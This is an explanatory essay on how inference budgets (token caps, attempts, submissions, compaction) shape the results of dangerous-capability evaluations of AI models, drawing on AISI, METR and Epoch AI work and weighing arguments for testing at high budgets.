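# Inference budgets in assessments of dangerous AI capabilities

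## What an inference budget is in a test for dangerous capabilities

AI developers and government institutes test language models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a pathogen. In every such test, the evaluators must set an inference budget, which is the amount of computation the model may use on a task before they stop it. They measure the budget in tokens, steps, hours or dollars, and it may cover one attempt at the task or many.

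A low score can result from either a weak model or a small budget. A model that fails a hacking task on a small budget may complete it on a larger one, and a person or group trying to use the model to cause serious harm has no reason to stop at the evaluators' budget.

### Training compute, inference compute and tokens

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce a model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) splits training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which developers refine it with methods such as reinforcement learning. Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model on a request. Developers also run models during training to generate data, but a test's inference budget includes only the compute used on the test's own tasks.

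The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference on every task and can spend far more on some tasks than on others. In Ord's example, someone might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question. Pre-training a larger model doesn't offer this choice, because the larger model costs more to run on every task. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, showed the value of this flexibility when its score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose as OpenAI let it use more compute per answer.

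The usual unit is the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* equates a token to about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. But tokens differ in price. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) gives prices for the model GPT-5.4 Mini of $0.75 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $4.50 per million output tokens (what it writes), and therefore counts an input token as 0.17 of an output token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an input token as half an output token, and an input token that the provider has already processed and cached as a tenth of a fresh one. The same run would have different totals under these two rules, so a budget of "five million tokens" is ambiguous unless the evaluators say which tokens they counted and how.

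### Agents, context windows and compaction

An agent works in a loop, while a chatbot stops after answering a question. The agent's model chooses an action, such as running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and this loop.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read in one request. The instructions, tool descriptions and whole history of the run count against it, as Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains. Once a request no longer fits, the provider rejects it and the session stalls. Long runs hit this limit early. They also use tokens quickly, because the scaffold resends the history at each step. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history that takes 50 more steps will read at least five million tokens.

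Compaction lets a run continue when its history grows too long. The scaffold replaces the older part with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and used its software. According to AISI's *Compaction*, that software also offers cruder methods, either deleting old tool results or dropping a share of the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a method that condenses the history into a form people cannot read. A run without compaction can stall long before it reaches a cap of 50 million tokens, while poor compaction lets the run continue but may lose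 details such as a password the model found two hours earlier.

### Tests of models and trials with people

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do tasks that would enable serious harm. One of AISI's evaluations, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The agent must chain 32 steps, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving between machines, to take data from a protected database.

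An uplift trial instead measures people, comparing participants who have a model's help with participants who do not on tasks relevant to a hazard. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices on laboratory tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic material. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate on these tasks than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

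Developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation research organisation METR, found thresholds in nine companies' policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if adequate protections were not ready in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer can release a model with weaker safeguards if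 it scores below a threshold. If the model scored low because evaluators stopped its runs early, the release decision depends on the cap they set.

### The parts of a budget

A single token figure hides several separate limits. The settings that McFadyen and colleagues chose show how they fit together.

| Part of the budget | What it limits | Setting in McFadyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Reasoning tokens in one call to the model | 16,000 |
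| Length of an attempt | All tokens from the starting state to the end of the run | 5–30 million; 50 and 100 million in two sets of cyber tests |
| Submissions | Answers the model may hand in during one attempt | Up to 999 |
| Number of attempts | Fresh runs at the same task | 5 under each feedback condition |
| Human time | Hours that people spend working with the model | None; the agents worked alone |

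Any of these can restrict the model even when the others are generous. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) begins with the smallest-scale failure, in which a response hits its generation limit before reaching the answer and the model appears unable to solve the problem. One attempt can also have two caps. *Agent in a Bottle* limits each run to both 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens.

The effect of a submission limit depends on what feedback the model gets after each submission. McFadyen and colleagues ran one condition in which the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and another in which it was told whether the answer was correct. They allowed 999 submissions, but an attempt could end sooner because a separate model stopped it after judging three or more consecutive answers equivalent.

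Human time is the main constraint in uplift trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten participants without a science background worked through many written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and some programming experience, typically completed one long task each. The hours available limit how many questions participants can ask and how many answers they can check, however many tokens they are allowed.

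Under a fixed inference budget, more attempts means shorter attempts. A budget of 50 million tokens allows one attempt of 50 million, five of 10 million, or ten of 5 million. If the shortest route to a solution takes 8 million tokens, all ten of the 5-million-token attempts fail. But if an agent tends to commit early to a wrong idea, nine new attempts may help more than spending another 45 million tokens on the first one, provided someone can tell which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues compared such splits with the same total budget and found that the better split depended on the task. Going from one attempt to ten raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

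It can be hard to tell where an attempt ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that an agent may store intermediate results that a different agent picks up later. It is then unclear which agent's budget the stored work should count against.

Published results often omit these limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their five general benchmarks, mostly company announcements, model documentation and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 56% did not report how many attempts the model had at each task, and 46% did not report how many submissions were allowed.

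### The scaling curve

Since the score depends on the budget, the natural thing to report is the score at every budget up to the cap. That is a scaling curve. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from individual runs. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it never does, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The curve for that run is

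$$S_i(t) = s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The run counts as zero until it succeeds and as one from then on. The curve for $N$ runs is their average:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

Suppose evaluators run a model five times on one hacking task with a cap of 50 million tokens. Four runs succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 35 million tokens, and the fifth never does. At a budget of 2 million tokens one run in five had succeeded, so the curve stands at 20%. It stands at 40% at 10 million, 60% at 20 million and 80% at 50 million. The evaluators did not have to repeat the test at each budget, because one set of long runs gives every point below the cap. (This shortcut assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. An agent that can check its remaining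 tokens, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, might pace itself differently.)

Now suppose the evaluators had set the cap at 10 million tokens. They would have reported 40%, without showing that two of the three failed runs would have succeeded with more budget. Under this scoring rule, a run that has succeeded stays successful, so the curve can only rise or stay flat as the budget grows. If it is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability and not the ceiling, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it. The difference could determine whether a model is released. In an illustration from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, and so cross a capability threshold.

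When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens, performance was still rising at the limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. AISI also keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on a suite of shorter cyber tasks, knowing that the cap artificially lowers success rates. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons, meaning the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. A low cap is defensible for comparing models, but the results are a poor guide to what any of them could do for someone willing to spend more.

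If the curve flattens before the cap, it has reached a plateau, and the score is probably close to the most that set-up can elicit. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. In the five-run example, the score rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 80% at 50 million, a slope of about 66 points per tenfold increase, but a single run accounts for the whole rise.

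That sensitivity to one run also makes a capped result less reliable as a lower bound. Two successes in five may be luck, and the model's true success rate at 10 million tokens could be below 40%. The scoring rule can also undermine the lower bound. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. If only the last answer counts, a larger budget can lower the score, so a capped result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

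### What a failure can mean

A model may fail a task because it is unable to do it, because it ran out of budget, or because the evaluators elicited it poorly. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or budget. The score does not distinguish between these causes. For example, *Thinking Costs Tokens* marks a run that exhausts its budget as incorrect, the same as an invalid answer.

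Recording how each run ended helps show whether a larger budget might have changed the result. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models correctness feedback, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because the tokens ran out. On the software-engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the failures ended with the model repeating itself. A higher cap might turn some of the TerminalBench failures into successes. It would do little for a model that keeps submitting the same wrong patch, though a different prompt or scaffold might help.

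The effects of budget and elicitation are hard to separate, because a better scaffold often makes the model use more inference. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that had the coding agent Codex stop and report its difficulties raised scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 but also used more tokens in every comparison. The extra inference may have caused the gains, or it may equally have resulted from them, since an agent that gets further has more levels to work on.

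Evaluators can look for the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time. If raising the token cap turns failures into successes while everything else stays fixed, the budget was the problem. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed to finish under a 10-million-token cap, and evaluators could have wrongly concluded that none was capable of it. If raising the cap makes no difference, evaluators can then vary the scaffold, the prompts or the model's fine-tuning. Inability becomes the best explanation only after those changes fail too, and even then the conclusion holds only for the methods the evaluators tried.

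## The argument for testing at high budgets, and the objections

Whether evaluators need to know what a model can do on a larger budget depends on who could use it later and how much those people could spend. The argument for high budgets has four premises:

1. The purpose of the assessment is to estimate what plausible misusers could do with the model while it is available to them.
2. Some of those misusers can spend more on a task than the evaluators did.
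3. More spending raises the model's success on the hazardous task.
4. Nothing else stops the misusers first.

If all four hold, a model's failure on the evaluators' budget doesn't show that the model is safe to release. Evaluators should then test at the budgets misusers could reach, or at least estimate how the model would perform at those budgets.

### What would make each premise false

The claim about purpose is a judgement that no measurement could refute, but people can reject it for tests with another aim. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of agents that attack and defend computer systems, argues that peak ability on a generous budget is an incomplete measure, because a company's security team needs good answers at a price it can afford. That is a sensible way to choose a product, but misusers' budgets matter more than customers' when deciding whether to release a model. Wei,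 Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models. Paying for more tokens is easier to foresee than most modifications. Ord points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

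The claim that some misusers can outspend evaluators is empirical, and it would be false if prices, account limits or detection kept every plausible misuser below the test's budget. It is hard to believe that they do so for current cyber tests. When AISI ran tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Evaluators must pay for many runs on many tasks, while a misuser may care about only one target. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring compute costs are already squeezing evaluators.

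The claim that more spending raises success is also empirical, and it fails wherever performance levels off below the evaluators' budget cap. Results on attack tasks mostly support the claim. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two simulated networks. But McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench flattened within the first 16,000 tokens, and in *Beyond Success Rate* the best defensive agents came close to their maximum within about 20 tool calls. Evaluators therefore have to check the claim separately for each hazard.

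The premise that nothing else stops the misusers is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim that something doesn't exist. A single bottleneck would falsify it if inference couldn't relieve that bottleneck and it stopped every plausible misuser. For example, the target may lock an account after a few failed logins, or a would-be poisoner may have no way to tell which of a thousand recipes works. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed no clear benefit from a model, perhaps because they lacked bench skills, but a trained biologist has those skills. In practice, evaluators can rarely prove that no such bottleneck exists. If nobody has shown a reliable obstacle, that is enough to make a low-budget failure unconvincing as evidence of safety, although it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

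The argument also requires a single misuser to have the money, gain from spending it and face no obstacles. A ransomware gang has funds and can see whether an attack worked, but it may have no interest in pathogens. A lone extremist may have the interest but no funds. The argument can therefore hold for one hazard and fail for another, even with the same model.

### Running costs and access

Ord's account of inference scaling gives a general reason to doubt that many misusers could afford a costly capability. If developers get their next gains by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Someone who steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) still has to pay for the inference, so the theft saves them little. Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to run, become less useful and less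 worrying for the same reason. Access also becomes less equal, and Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the versions of its models that use the most inference.

Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. A business that wants a million answers a day can't pay 100,000 times the usual price for each one, but a misuser who wants three answers might. High running costs therefore limit mass use but do little to prevent this kind of misuse. Inference scaling also adds to the danger, since it lets more models reach the required performance. Ord suggests regulators could rely more on capability evaluations that assume large inference budgets.

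*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replies to a separate post by Ord. He had argued that reinforcement learning helps models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. Epoch AI agrees that a new capability can be expensive at first, but estimates that its cost then falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, newer models need fewer tokens, and hardware gets cheaper. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500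 two years later.

Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow. Models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities as agents, and small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found evidence for both sides. The price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18. These trends are compatible, because each new gain at the frontier can take far more inference than the last. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among users with large budgets. But for a dangerous capability, the price of a fixed level of performance matters more. Making a particular pathogen doesn't become harder because the newest models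 can do harder mathematics. (Hacking is less clear-cut, since defenders can improve their systems in the meantime.)

### How quickly a budget gap closes

Falling prices strengthen the argument for high budgets because people who want to misuse a model can wait. A budget that nobody would spend on the day of release may be affordable a year later.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. He used the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each of several score levels, he tracked the cheapest model released so far that reached it and fitted a trend to the cost. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the more precise trends was an implausible 32,000-fold, because one score level included o1,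 an early and very expensive reasoning model. Without that level the average was 27-fold, a more cautious estimate than the median.

Suppose evaluators stop at 2 million tokens and the dangerous performance appears at 50 million, as in AISI's illustration. If prices fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the 50-million-token run will cost what the 2-million-token run costs today after

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln 25}{\ln r} \text{ months.}$$

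| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in price | Months to close a 25-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73-fold | 9.0 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, without the outlying score level | 27-fold | 11.7 |
| Epoch AI, fastest rate | 10-fold | 16.8 |
| Epoch AI, slowest rate | 5-fold | 24.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models on science questions | 4.6-fold | 25.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheaper hardware alone | 1.4-fold | 108 |

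The gap closes in about 9 to 12 months on Ruiloba Portilla's figures and in about two years on the slower estimates. Even two years is short compared with how long people can keep using a published model.

Except for the hardware figure, these rates follow the cheapest model at each level of performance, which is usually a newer one. They don't mean that one model becomes 73 times cheaper to run within a year. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a proprietary model's token price changing. The developer of a hosted model can also retire it, tighten its safeguards, or test it again when better methods appear, so the assessment needs to hold only until the next review.

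Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Whoever holds them benefits from each new generation of chips and from better software for running models, and can also improve the scaffold or use the model's outputs to train a smaller, cheaper model. Cheaper hardware alone would take nine years to close the gap, but the holder can combine it with these other savings. The assessment made before release has to cover the whole period over which these savings build up, which is why falling prices matter most for open or stolen weights.

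A developer might answer that its own release adds little because other companies' cheaper models will reach the same level anyway. This is a fair point about some of the price decline, but it holds only if those companies offer the same dangerous capability without adequate safeguards.

### A rich misuser could hire experts

Someone with $100,000 to spend on an attack could hire human hackers instead of using a model. If the hackers would do the job better, the model adds nothing at that budget, and evaluators have little reason to test it there.

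METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure AI ability, offers a useful way to frame this. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score an agent achieves for an expenditure of $x$, and $s_H(x)$ the score a human achieves for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest amount at which the agent still matches or beats the human:

$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}.$$

METR expects that on most tasks today, agents' performance levels off at smaller budgets than humans' does, so agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones. If so, the objection holds for budgets above the point where humans overtake agents. But by the same reasoning, evaluators should test up to that point, because below it a model achieves more than a human for the same money.

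For hacking, the horizon seems to lie well above common test budgets. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks takes a human 12 hours, or $600 of work at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Even if an attempt cost $60, more than any run in AISI's 50-million-token tests, the model would match an expert who never fails as long as it succeeded one time in ten. (This assumes that attempts are independent and that the misuser can recognise a success.)

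Rising inference costs don't necessarily mean that models are getting more expensive relative to human experts. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons for the rise. Models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may use more compute relative to what a human would cost. Only the second reason makes hiring an expert a better deal. Ord thinks the first human-level systems may for a while cost more than equivalent human labour, and during that period the objection would be right about price. But even on most of the slower estimates above, a model that cost 25 times as much as the expert would fall to the expert's price within about two years.

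The comparison also assumes that the expert can be hired. An expert approached about a crime may refuse or go to the police, and very few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen. A model with poor safeguards doesn't present these problems. The objection is strongest for a state that already employs the experts. It has some force for ordinary hacking, where criminals can hire help, and very little for a small group seeking a biological weapon.

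### Cheap misuse by many people may matter more

Far more people can spend $10 than $50,000. Suppose 2,000 people each spend $10 on an attack and succeed 1% of the time, while five groups each spend $50,000 and succeed 60% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$\sum_j n_j\,S(b_j) = 2{,}000 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.6 = 20 + 3,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of misusers with budget $b_j$ and $S$ is the scaling curve. If all the attacks do equal harm, the cheap ones account for most of it. If the expensive ones release a pathogen and the cheap ones deface websites, the three could matter far more than the twenty.

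The objection is right that evaluators shouldn't report only the score at the highest budget. McFadyen and colleagues also argue that scores at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and scores at low budgets about accessibility and misuse by people with fewer resources. But evaluators can get both kinds of score from one set of long runs. Falling prices also make the high-budget scores relevant to people with fewer resources, since a capability that only five groups can afford this year may be within the budget of thousands of people in two years.

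Testing at a low budget is sometimes enough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could reveal almost nothing more on those tasks, so AISI needs harder ones.

### Very high budgets produce false alarms

With enough attempts, a weak model can pass a test by luck. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. METR gives the example of AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

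Whether the 63% is a false alarm depends on the misuser's situation. Someone trying to crack a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like and will see when it works. For them the figure is accurate, provided they make 1,000 attempts. For someone attacking a live network that blocks intruders after the first mistake, the relevant figure is 0.1%. If the task is to design a toxin, the misuser may have 999 bad designs and one good one, with no practical way to tell which is good. The evaluators would still record a success, because they have the answer key. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider correctness feedback most realistic where an external check already exists, such as running the code.

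Evaluators can avoid many false alarms without lowering the budget by giving the model only the retries and feedback that someone misusing it would have. They can also report the cost per success, because a capability that costs $5 million per success calls for a different response from one that costs $50. AISI and the security company Irregular calculate this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose as more of the tokens went into runs that were already bound to fail.

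Plateaus also offer some protection against false alarms, but less than they might seem to. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to longer runs among models from every release period he examined, but his analysis excludes repeated sampling, which creates most of that risk.

A false alarm can delay a harmless model or burden it with unnecessary safeguards, but if testing misses a dangerous capability and the weights are published, the release can't be undone. This difference favours generous budgets, up to a point. If every model crossed a capability threshold after a million retries, the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest, and developers would have good reason to ignore it.

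### The money would be better spent on other elicitation

Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They imagined an adversary with eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The adversary's agent ran on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and began with a 58% success rate on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use the compute:

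- repeating the attempt
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow

Revising the agent's instructions worked best, outperforming repeated attempts with the same compute. The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level, without help from a human expert or a stronger model. Allowing more steps often helped little because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. An evaluator who spent the whole $36 on repeated attempts would have underestimated what the adversary could do.

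But each revision of the instructions needs another attempt, which uses more inference, so a tight cap would have hidden this gain as well. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the success rate stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

The savings from a low cap may also be small. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550, which would cover a skilled engineer's pay for only a short time. The objection is stronger when runs are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. At that price, evaluators would do well to improve the prompts and scaffold on short, cheap runs before paying for long ones.

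The method that works best with a small token budget may not work best with a larger one. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget among ten attempts beat a single long attempt once the total reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the single attempt stayed ahead until the total reached about 9 million. Evaluators who compared the two methods on FrontierMath at 1 million tokens would have chosen the single attempt, which would have been the wrong choice at 10 million.

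## How measured capability changes with the budget

Extra inference raises success greatly on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Evaluators find out which by running models under a high inference cap and recording when the model succeeds at each task. Most of these experiments concern hacking, where evaluators can score an attack automatically.

### Hacking tasks at up to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators could reasonably keep budgets small because many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly cost more money. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks on frontier models from before November 2025 and on models from that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's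 loop. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more and productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The first 5.4 points take an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, and the last 5.4 take an extra 25 million. Evaluators therefore have no obvious place to stop, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many extra tokens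 as the one before.

A later analysis by AISI suggests why the curve rises so steadily. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, agents used more tokens on tasks that take a skilled human longer. This was true even when AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, by any agent. Each increase in the budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks.

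In the March study, AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that budget matters, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. They also couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. The scaffold can't explain all of the gain, because newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

### Mathematics, software, medicine and exam questions

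Hacking might be a special case, so McFadyen and colleagues looked at other fields. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same basic scaffold. They added AISI's data on two hacking tests. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. The combined data cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. Each model made five attempts at each task under each feedback condition.

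For those five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest. The gains look very uneven, partly because some caps were much further above the usual budget than others. The last column of the table therefore divides each gain by $\log_{10}(\text{cap}/\text{usual budget})$ to give the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

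| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This correction changes the result for TerminalBench the most. Its scores rose 1.3 points with a cap only about 1.4 times the usual budget, so they were rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's. SWE-Bench Pro still looks nearly flat. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the models had 625 times the usual number of tokens.

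Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam vary widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report a spread of plus or minus 11.0 points on the first and 10.4 on the second, almost as large as the average gains. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. The training data of some newer models may also have included public FrontierMath problems. The evidence that budget matters is therefore weaker for mathematics than for hacking, although the gains are similar in size.

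### Two figures for software engineering

According to AISI's summary of this research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows much smaller gains on these benchmarks, of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Both can be right because they describe different parts of the curve. Published budgets for TerminalBench run from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens, and those for SWE-Bench Pro run from 473,000 to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of each range, while AISI's figure starts near the bottom. On SWE-Bench Pro the two measurements don't overlap at all, since AISI's stops at 10 million tokens and the other starts at 16 million. Much of the improvement comes in the first few million tokens, and by 16 million there is little left to gain. (This holds whether AISI's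 25% means percentage points or a relative increase.)

An evaluator who picks a budget from the low end of published practice could miss a large gain, while one who picks from the high end would miss very little on these two benchmarks.

The effect of larger budgets also varies among software tasks, so results from one set are a poor basis for choosing a cap for another. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. But AISI also notes that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

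### Testing whether a curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues' test for a plateau uses the slope of the curve over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $S$ is the score in percentage points, and a slope below 1 counts as a plateau.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed, with no clear pattern by model age, and on HealthBench every model had stopped improving.

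The threshold for a plateau is strict. Because $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, a model has reached a plateau only if its score rose by less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. Five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks make 355 runs, so each success adds 0.28 points, and two successes after 25 million tokens put a model above the threshold. With 60 runs on FrontierMath, one late success gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model can therefore be classed as "still improving" because its score is climbing steeply or because it had a couple of lucky late runs. Evaluators should report the slope and the number of late successes behind it.

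A poor scaffold can make scores plateau even when extra inference could still help. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. For HealthBench, they suggest that models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, that the automated grader may not distinguish the better answers, or that the scaffold may not suit the task. Only the first explanation would mean that extra inference can't help.

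### What newer models do with the extra tokens

A newer model can beat its predecessor by solving tasks the older model never solved, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate attempts solved it, which screens out most lucky successes. Reliability was the share of attempts that solved such a task, and efficiency was the number of output tokens a solution took. They estimated how each measure changed across model generations, adjusting for task difficulty. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

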